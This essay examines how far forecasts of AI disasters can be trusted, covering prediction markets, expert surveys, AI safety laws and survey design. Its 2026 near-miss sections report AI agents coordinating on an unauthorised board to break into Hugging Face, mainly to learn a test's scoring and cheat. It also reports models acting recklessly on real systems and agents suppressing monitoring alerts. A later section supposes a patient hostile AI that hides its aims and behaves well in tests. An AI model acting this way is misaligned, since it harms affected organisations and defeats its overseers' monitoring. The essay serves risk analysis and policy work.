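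Warnings help more if the largest disasters become possible later than small ones. If a billion-death disaster could happen only in the second half of the period, a smaller one would come first in about 65% of cases. Forecasts from the XPT, the 2022 tournament, are consistent with such a delay because they imply that later AI catastrophes would be deadlier.

Precautions make the curve steeper only if large disasters tend to come later than small ones or if the precautions work better against large ones. Even then, it takes very reliable protection to turn the market's curve into an ordinary one. Raising the exponent from 0.15 to 0.5 would mean lowering the chance of a billion deaths from 7% to about 0.025%, so protection would have to fail in no more than about 1 case in 280. Protection that worked nine times out of ten would be a great success, but would raise the exponent only to 0.29.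 (Manifold's traders have presumably allowed for some reaction already, so none of this is a correction to their prices.)

### What forecasters expect

Participants in the LEAP expert panel disagreed about whether an AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some expected warning events to trigger protective mandates before that many people died. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt.

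The panel seems to expect governments to act before a disaster. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. The same experts' answers imply only about a 16% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031. Those who expected early restrictions took Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought such voluntary restraint would replace government action.

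Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company had already released them, so the order did not meet the terms of the question.

The five traders on Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable …* gave an 87% chance that more than a year would pass between the hundredth death attributable to AI and an event that kills a billion people. The hundred deaths can add up over many incidents, so that threshold is much easier to reach than 100 deaths in a single disaster.

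Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, commented that very few people expect Manifold to survive a disaster that kills a billion people. He suggested asking instead whether AI will directly kill at least 100 people in one dramatic disaster before it can do all the main kinds of scientific work in at least one hard science. He also offered a looser version that allows the disaster to come up to two years after that point, but thought a warning that late would be at least ten years too late. Although he measured time against AI's capabilities rather than against the death of a billion people, his objection that the warning would come too late also applies to the one-year gap if the hundredth death comes when AI can already do the work of scientists.

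A year is also a short time for making laws. California's main law on advanced AI took almost nine months from proposal to enactment, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, but the act takes effect only in January 2027. Both laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, which takes much less time than building defences against an epidemic.

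### Deaths attributed to AI so far

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* counted more than 1,200 entries between the database's launch in November 2020 and 2025. Most of the attention to AI-related deaths has gone to car crashes, suicides and war.

In April 2024 the US road-safety regulator linked Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, to at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused it. Each crash killed very few people.

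Families have also sued AI companies over suicides. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a suit by the mother of a woman who died. In October 2026 the legal nonprofit Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed the court records and found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Some cases ended in settlements, so the number of deaths that chatbots have caused still rests on allegations.

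War is the most likely place to find a single AI-related event with more than 100 deaths. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that Israeli officers had used an AI audio tool to help locate a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, in Gaza in October 2023. The air strike that killed him also killed more than 125 civilians, according to the monitoring group Airwars. But people chose the target and ordered the strike, and nobody knows whether they would have found him without the tool.

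The table shows how three forecasting questions would treat deaths of each kind.

| Kind of death | Manifold series | Manifold, 100 deaths or $1 billion | Manifold, 1,000 deaths by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving or driver-assisted cars | Only if one fault caused at least 100 deaths | No, because separate incidents don't add up | Yes for a self-driving fleet, whose deaths add up |
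| Suicides linked to chatbots | Only if one fault caused at least 100 deaths | Yes, if a chatbot persuades 100 people | Only if an investigation ties a specific toll to the system |
| Strikes with AI-assisted targeting | No, if the AI correctly followed authorised orders | Only if the operators did not intend the strike | Yes, if AI was a primary cause |

The strike on Biari would therefore settle none of them. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute was still asking when an AI-driven event would first kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. So AI has contributed to at least one event with more than 100 deaths, but there is no well-documented case in which it was the main cause.

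Ordinary software has already contributed to accidents that killed more than 100 people. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed 189 people after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing and the US regulator sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying. Less than five months later, the same software contributed to a second crash that killed 157, and regulators then grounded the aircraft worldwide. Manifold's market on 100 deaths or $1 billion excludes traditional software bugs, so neither crash would count. The case is still a useful precedent because the first crash gave clear warning of the fault behind the second, and the response was too weak to prevent it.

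A smaller disaster is easier to ignore as a warning when the larger one would involve a different kind of danger. One trader in Manifold's 1,000-death market expects AI weapons to kill that many people within ten years. Those deaths would settle the market's question, but many people would attribute them to war and see no need for better protection against engineered pathogens.

### The near misses of 2026

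In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, repeatedly entered computer systems without permission. None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone.

The largest incident took place in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 agents posted on the board within a few hours of the first message. The agents' most common motive was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, and they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

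The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The AI Incident Database also lists a Reuters report that the agents compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs.

The incident supports part of the case for gradual growth, because a small act of cheating spread to hundreds of agents in days. It also shows how easily people miss a warning. Greenblatt cites OpenAI's own account that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

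The delay was longer in Australia. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government was planning tighter rules. The danger here was slight, but a three-month delay would take up much of the warning time before a fast-growing disaster.

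Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September assessment, staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The incidents are evidence that a capable system can do harm through carelessness, without a hostile plan.

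Meta also revealed that one of its models had reached a real organisation during an evaluation, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports. METR had already recorded dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. So at least near misses are common enough for people to learn from them long before anything kills 100 people.

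### What changed afterwards

OpenAI responded quickly. Five weeks after the attack, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it intended to release and said that its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold. The company had also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its automatic monitoring. The monitoring system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

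OpenAI took these steps partly because of the attack and partly because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety rules class as critical. We can't tell how much the company would have done in response to the attack alone.

Its main rival, Anthropic, did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Both companies slowed some releases, but neither stopped developing more powerful models.

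*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why a smaller disaster might not prompt protection. It models a race between two developers in which the winner takes nearly everything. A disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when each compares leading with following. A warning event can therefore convince both that a disaster would be worse than they thought without changing their incentive to hurry. If a developer trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, the warning can even make it speed up. In this model, a warning helps only if it leads to something that changes the payoffs, such as legal liability.

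OpenAI's pause suggests that the model is too simple, because the company accepted some delay without a new law. But a two-week pause is a small concession, and the model's point about payoffs is a good way to judge what governments have done since.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it has been transparent and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

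The state is asking for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000, far too little to change anyone's incentives. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misled customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which could matter much more, but no court has ruled on those demands yet.

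### Fifty deaths in law

The California suit relies on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. The state already had a law on advanced AI, SB 53, but an official at its emergency office told the news site Mission Local that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

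- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold as California's SB 53 and nearly the same wording. So does the Illinois law that takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The California and New York thresholds were both higher at first. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* gives New York's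 original figure as 100 or more.

If AI disasters follow the market's curve, which has an exponent of 0.15, lowering the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 would increase the number of qualifying disasters by only about 11%. With the exponent for terrorist attacks, 1.4, the number would be about 2.6 times as large.

The duty to report is narrower than the definition suggests. All three states require developers to report four types of critical safety incident, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that three of those types require actual harm. One death or injury is enough if a developer loses control of a model. The fourth type requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls. But the deception must occur outside tests designed to elicit it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The institute considers it far from clear whether the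 attack on Hugging Face had to be reported under any of the three states' laws.

The laws require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to assess their models before anyone has died. The threshold of 50 deaths also covers every larger toll, and the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out many disasters that probably couldn't grow. It would probably exclude a faulty AI controller that blacked out a city and killed 200 people, but it would include help with a biological weapon or an escape from human control. The laws therefore cover the most likely routes to a billion deaths better than the low threshold suggests.

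Unlike the limits for dams and chemical plants, these laws treat every death toll above 50 alike, which is a weakness. A developer's plan can satisfy them without treating a risk to a billion people as more serious than a risk to 60. New York's largest fine, for a repeat violation, is $3 million, or 0.6% of the minimum annual revenue that qualifies a company as a large developer under the act.

Reporting deadlines matter most for disasters that grow by themselves. If a death toll doubled every week, it would more than quadruple in the 15 days California allows for a report and grow by about a third in New York's 72 hours. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours when a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under international health rules, a government must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox or of a new type of human influenza,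 whether or not the patient survives. An equivalent rule for AI would require a report whenever a model copied itself out of its developer's control, even if no one was hurt.

### Systems that hide their aims

These measures all depend on somebody noticing a problem, but a hostile AI that waited until it could win would give no warning through its behaviour.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that AI systems do not yet reliably hide their aims, since hundreds of agents left records that investigators could read of what they were doing and why. But those records may become less useful. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual motives. Boone describes later findings by OpenAI, which California cites in its complaint, that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts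 and that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

Correcting visible misbehaviour can also make the remaining danger harder to see. In an invented example, a new AI system has a 94% chance of being safe, a 3% chance of being hostile and careless, and a 3% chance of being hostile and patient. The chance of getting through a year without a serious incident is 90% for the safe system, 10% for the careless one and 99% for the patient one. After a year without incidents, the chance that the system is hostile falls from 6% to 3.7%. This is reassuring, but about nine tenths of the remaining risk now comes from the patient kind, and more years without incidents would not reduce that risk.

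The argument applies only to AI systems with hostile aims of their own. A terrorist who uses AI to make a pathogen may fail several times first, and a military system can cause a false alarm without starting a war. Even for hostile AI, the first warning could come from a weaker or more reckless system than the one that eventually poses the greatest danger. People would then have to accept that evidence about one system is relevant to another, which is harder than deciding to ground an aircraft after another of the same model has crashed.

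Researchers can try to expose such a system through controlled tests. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how to set up controlled scenarios that would serve as convincing warnings. A patient system might recognise the scenario as a test and behave well. By contrast, the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents mistakenly acted on real companies' systems as if they were still in a simulation.

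## How far forecasts of very large death tolls can be trusted

The curve of AI forecasts is flatter than the historical curve for any type of disaster. Forecasters may believe that AI disasters would keep growing where wars and plagues usually stop, but the way markets and surveys collect forecasts may also have flattened the curve. Overestimating every probability by the same factor would leave the slope unchanged, so overestimation could flatten the curve only if it grew with the death toll. If the true curve had the exponent for interstate wars, 0.53, the overestimate would have to grow about 2.4-fold with every tenfold rise in deaths to produce the market's exponent of 0.15. It would then be about 460 times as large at one billion deaths as at 100.

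### What keeps market prices wrong

Traders correct a wrong price on a prediction market only if they think it is worth the effort. Manifold's page for its question on ten million deaths listed nine traders and 262 units of play money, about a quarter of what the site offers new users to start trading.

Prices in such a market can remain contradictory. When one series had prices of 55% for 1,000 deaths and 56% for 10,000, a trader could have bought Yes on 1,000 deaths for 55 and No on 10,000 for 44. The pair cost 99 and would pay at least 100, because at least one of the two bets had to win. Evidently nobody took this guaranteed profit of 1%, which would have been paid years later in play money.

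Manifold has versions of *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* with different deadlines, each with three traders. The price was 10% for disasters before 2040 and 24% in the version for 2045, which implies more risk in the five years from 2040 than in all the years before. Noise like this makes the change from one point on a curve to the next unreliable, but it does not obviously push forecasts up or down.

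The long wait for a payout biases prices upward. In *The curve of AI death*, scrooge mcduck points out that even people who bet on No can get better annual returns elsewhere. At the April 2025 price, a trader who was certain that no AI disaster would kill a billion people could buy No for 93 and collect 100 in January 2040, a return of about 0.5% a year. To earn 5% a year, the trader would have needed a Yes price of about 51%. Someone who is sure that AI will soon kill 100 people can collect as soon as it happens, so the wait keeps prices high mainly for the largest tolls, which flattens the curve.

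Manifold advertises that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. An error of that size hardly matters for a forecast of 78%. It matters more for the market's 7% chance of a billion deaths, which is only seven points above the chance of about 0.015% implied by the exponent for interstate wars. The average also can't include forecasts made 15 years ahead, because Manifold has not existed that long.

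On the other hand, dead winners can't collect, which lowers the prices for the largest tolls. Suppose a trader puts the chance of a billion deaths at 14% and thinks half of those disasters would also end Manifold. Manifold would then survive in 93% of cases, including 7% in which Yes wins, so the trader should value a Yes share at about 7.5% of its full payout. Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem with a Manifold market on extinction by 2030 that cancels all bets before the deadline, so that traders in effect bet on how the price will move. It stood at 13% when an ordinary market on the same outcome stood at 5%, although his market may also have attracted people who share his views.

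The price for a billion deaths could therefore be 7% whether most traders thought the true probability was 20% or close to zero, so the price alone doesn't show what most of them thought.

### One question, two answer formats

Surveys avoid these problems because nobody has to wait for a payout, but their answers can depend enormously on the format. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute described the clearest example to Rodriguez and Harris. The institute asked several hundred members of the public the same extinction questions as participants in its 2022 tournament, the XPT. The public's median estimates for human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

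The institute then gave the same people a list of eight or ten known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for odds instead of percentages. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop for the same event.

The lower numbers are not necessarily more accurate. In a follow-up, the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one left. They may have had no idea of the right number, or they may have wanted to say "as unlikely as possible". The original experiment also changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more.

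One person's answer suggests that comparisons can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000.

The public's answers are unstable even when given as percentages. In an earlier survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024), US respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave 15% as an optimist's estimate.

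The format in which people state probabilities should matter much more for the largest death tolls than for the smallest. Percentages work well for somebody who thinks AI will probably kill 100 people. But a person who thinks a billion deaths very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind, even if they believe the probability is closer to 1 in 100,000. If their curve starts at 78% for 100 deaths, the 1% answer gives it an exponent of 0.27, while their actual belief would give 0.70. Rounding up that one answer would be enough to make a curve as steep as those for wars look as flat as the one for measles.

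As of Karger's 2024 interview, the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee expected a smaller effect in these groups, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change the estimates completely. Superforecasters do at least give probabilities well below 1%, as their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%.

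### How well people handle small probabilities

Older research also suggests that people struggle to tell small probabilities apart. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chances of a serious accident at different chemical plants. They concluded that people need fairly rich context, such as comparisons with car accidents, to judge which plants are safer. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes how fear makes this worse. People may value removing one risk almost as much as removing another that is equally dreadful but 20 times as likely.

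According to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022), people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate that of very likely ones. This would flatten a severity curve by lowering forecasts for small disasters and raising them for very large ones. If forecasters' stated odds were the square root of the correct odds, for example, the market's 78% for 100 deaths would be corrected to 93% and its 7% for a billion deaths to 0.6%. The exponent would double from 0.15 to 0.32, still well below the 0.53 for interstate wars. To reach 0.53, the correct odds would have to be the stated odds raised to a power greater than three, so this bias would have to be very strong to explain the flat curve by itself.

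Skilled forecasters are better at distinguishing small probabilities. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found that replacing precise numbers with words or a few broad categories makes geopolitical forecasts less accurate, and that the best forecasters lose the most accuracy. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which studies early warning of mass atrocities, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. This is good evidence that some people can distinguish small probabilities, though mass atrocities are far more common than disasters that kill a billion people.

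### Scores that barely notice the tail

Forecasters usually improve by seeing their scores, but the common scoring rules barely penalize errors in forecasts of very small probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 0% or 2% scores worse than a forecast of 1% by an average of 0.0001. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues that current scores therefore penalize forecasters too little for ignoring tail risks and don't reward them much for foreseeing extreme events. It describes forecasting as useful mainly for events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%.

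Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, worry that forecasters may overestimate the probability of rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except for never giving a probability below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A judge would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would get the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the judge would still need about a hundred million.

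So many questions are needed because the two forecasters differ only on the 1% of events with the lowest probabilities, and luck on the other events hides that difference. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough with either score, or about 1,000 if all of them concerned events with a true probability below 1%, which would be a large but possible study.

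Researchers can also test people immediately by asking about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. Karger described such an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. It is still unclear whether people who are good at estimating deaths from lightning are also good at estimating deaths from AI.

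The logarithmic score is also asymmetric, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the upper end of their range. More precisely, it rewards them for reporting the mean of their range. Someone who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 5% should say about 2.5%. That may be their honest overall probability, but it flattens the curve, just as averaging different people's forecasts does.

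Small errors in probability also correspond to large errors in deaths. On Manifold's curve, the probability only halves, from 36% to 18%, as the death toll rises from 10,000 to ten million. *The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) explains that converting a probability into a loss magnifies any error, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1 while a loss has no such limit. The paper concludes that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the statistical methods for assessing tail risk. But those methods need a record of large events, and no such record exists for AI.

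### Who answers

According to the discussion of the institute's announcement, about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists consider extinction from AI one of the world's most important problems. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusually interested in such risks.

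Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias among AI researchers, who often chose their field because they believed AI could change the world, and among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism. They also warn that later forecasters could anchor on the XPT's published medians. Future panels might then agree more closely even if they have learned nothing new.

A panel of worried people would probably give higher forecasts, and those forecasts would probably fall less steeply as the death toll rose. In LEAP, the institute's later survey, the experts' forecast for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage was slightly below the superforecasters'. In the XPT, the AI experts' forecast was nearly six times the superforecasters' for a catastrophe by 2100, and nearly eight times for extinction. The experts' better knowledge of AI could also explain this pattern, but it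 would not explain why people who worried about AI also tended to worry about other dangers.

As participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger doesn't put much weight on this change, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months.

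The choice between median and mean matters more when forecasters disagree this much. The middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so the mean could easily be well above the median of 3%. Forecasters agree more closely when they have a record to start from. Samotsvety's six members gave between 10% and 30% for a natural pandemic that kills over a million people in a year, after noting that four pandemics in the past century implied about 33%. The same six people's answers for AI ranged from 1% to 40%.

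### What the XPT forecasters got right and wrong

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts from 2022. Four of the 38 questions were about AI progress, and both groups underestimated it. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
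|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple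 rule that continued existing trends, or one that assumed nothing would change.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so the results give little reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' high ones. The experts' better record on AI counts slightly in their favour, but it is based on four questions about test scores and a mathematics competition, so it is weak evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

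Some of the superforecasters' 2022 estimates were lower because the forecasters doubted that powerful AI would arrive. The errors on AI suggest that these doubts lowered the estimates too much. Most of the survey distortions have the opposite effect, making the largest disasters look too likely.

In the XPT, taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy on short-term questions by about one standard deviation, because people's mistakes partly cancel out. Shendruk (2026), however, argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that combining expert guesses about extinction only turns many baseless numbers into one. Taking the median would not correct a mistake that everybody makes, such as writing 1% for anything very unlikely.

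### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events or a reliable theory, and they think neither exists for extinction from AI. Forecasts of asteroid damage have both, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics connects the size of an impact to its damage. Without such support, they write, a probability is only a guess, and a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a guess that reasonable people can reject.

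They don't object to all forecasts about AI. They consider forecasts of technical milestones and economic effects more useful, because people can check them. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

They acknowledge that their point about similar events is a matter of degree. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four large tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015 to find better ways of predicting unique events. But a disaster that killed a billion people would be much further from past experience than anything those tournaments are likely to have covered.

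Karger mainly replies that people who make decisions about AI already rely on forecasts, whether or not they state them. Members of parliament who hold a hearing on extinction risk, for example, assume that the risk is large enough to matter. Writing the number down lets others see where they disagree. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay added that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that claim also needs an estimate of the risk. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

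Another reader pointed out that a forecast can be low because it assumes people will act to prevent the disaster. Better forecasters could not solve this problem. For example, people would probably try to deflect an asteroid on course for Earth, so a forecast of deaths that includes their efforts would be low, but they would still need to prepare. Forecasts of AI disasters are ambiguous in the same way, because each forecaster makes an unstated guess about future precautions.

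Comparisons between forecasts can be right even if the forecasts themselves are wrong. If every price in a threshold series is three times too high, the exponent is still correct. But most of the distortions described here are larger for larger tolls, so they don't cancel out within a series. Comparing different dangers at the same toll is safer, provided the same people answer in the same format. The superforecasters' curve was much steeper for biological attacks than for AI, but the format could be part of the reason, because they estimated the number of events for biological attacks and a probability for AI.

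Comparisons between forecasts and outside standards are the most vulnerable to the effects of question format. The superforecasters' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was about 700 times what regulators' limits for chemical plants would allow. If the format inflated their estimates as much as it inflated the public's, correcting for it would erase that gap.

### A better set of questions

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. A better survey can't solve these problems, but it could show whether the flat curve reflects what forecasters believe.

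One panel would give forecasts for all eight thresholds, from 100 deaths to one billion, with the same deadlines for each. Only deaths would count towards a threshold. The organisers would state which precautions to assume, or ask for one forecast with today's precautions and another with the precautions that forecasters expect.

The organisers would have to settle the difficult cases before anyone answered. Market creators on Manifold have often left these open. The Manifold market on 100 deaths or $1 billion excludes disasters in which AI was only a research assistant and includes those that an AI largely led, but its creator plans to cancel all bets if AI's role falls between the two. The market on 1,000 deaths adds together deaths from self-driving cars, but this rule appears only in a comment on its Manifold page. The organisers could avoid many such disputes by asking separately about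 accidents, deliberate misuse, war and loss of control.

The panel could avoid estimating tiny probabilities by taking one step at a time. Forecasters would first give the chance of at least 100 deaths, then the chance that a disaster of that size reaches 1,000, and so on. Each step has a probability of about 30% on a curve with the exponent for interstate wars and about 71% on the market's curve, both in the range where forecasters have proved useful. If someone said 40% at every step when the right answer was 30%, their estimate for a billion deaths would be about 7.5 times too high, but the public's answers may have contained a much larger error. Forecasters would also need a reminder that barriers can fail together.

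The same people would also estimate the chance of a billion deaths directly. A large difference between their two answers would show that they were confused, and they could then reconsider. Software could flag any curve in which the probability rises with the death toll or falls with a later deadline. The organisers would publish every forecaster's curve along with the median and the mean, so that readers could see whether the forecasters agreed on a flat curve or drew a mixture of steep and two-humped ones.

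Finally, a random half of the panel would give the direct estimates as percentages and the other half as odds, with a list of known probabilities for comparison. If both halves produced an exponent near 0.15, the format could not explain the flat curve. If the half that used odds produced an exponent near 0.5, most of the apparent risk of a billion deaths would depend on the survey's format.
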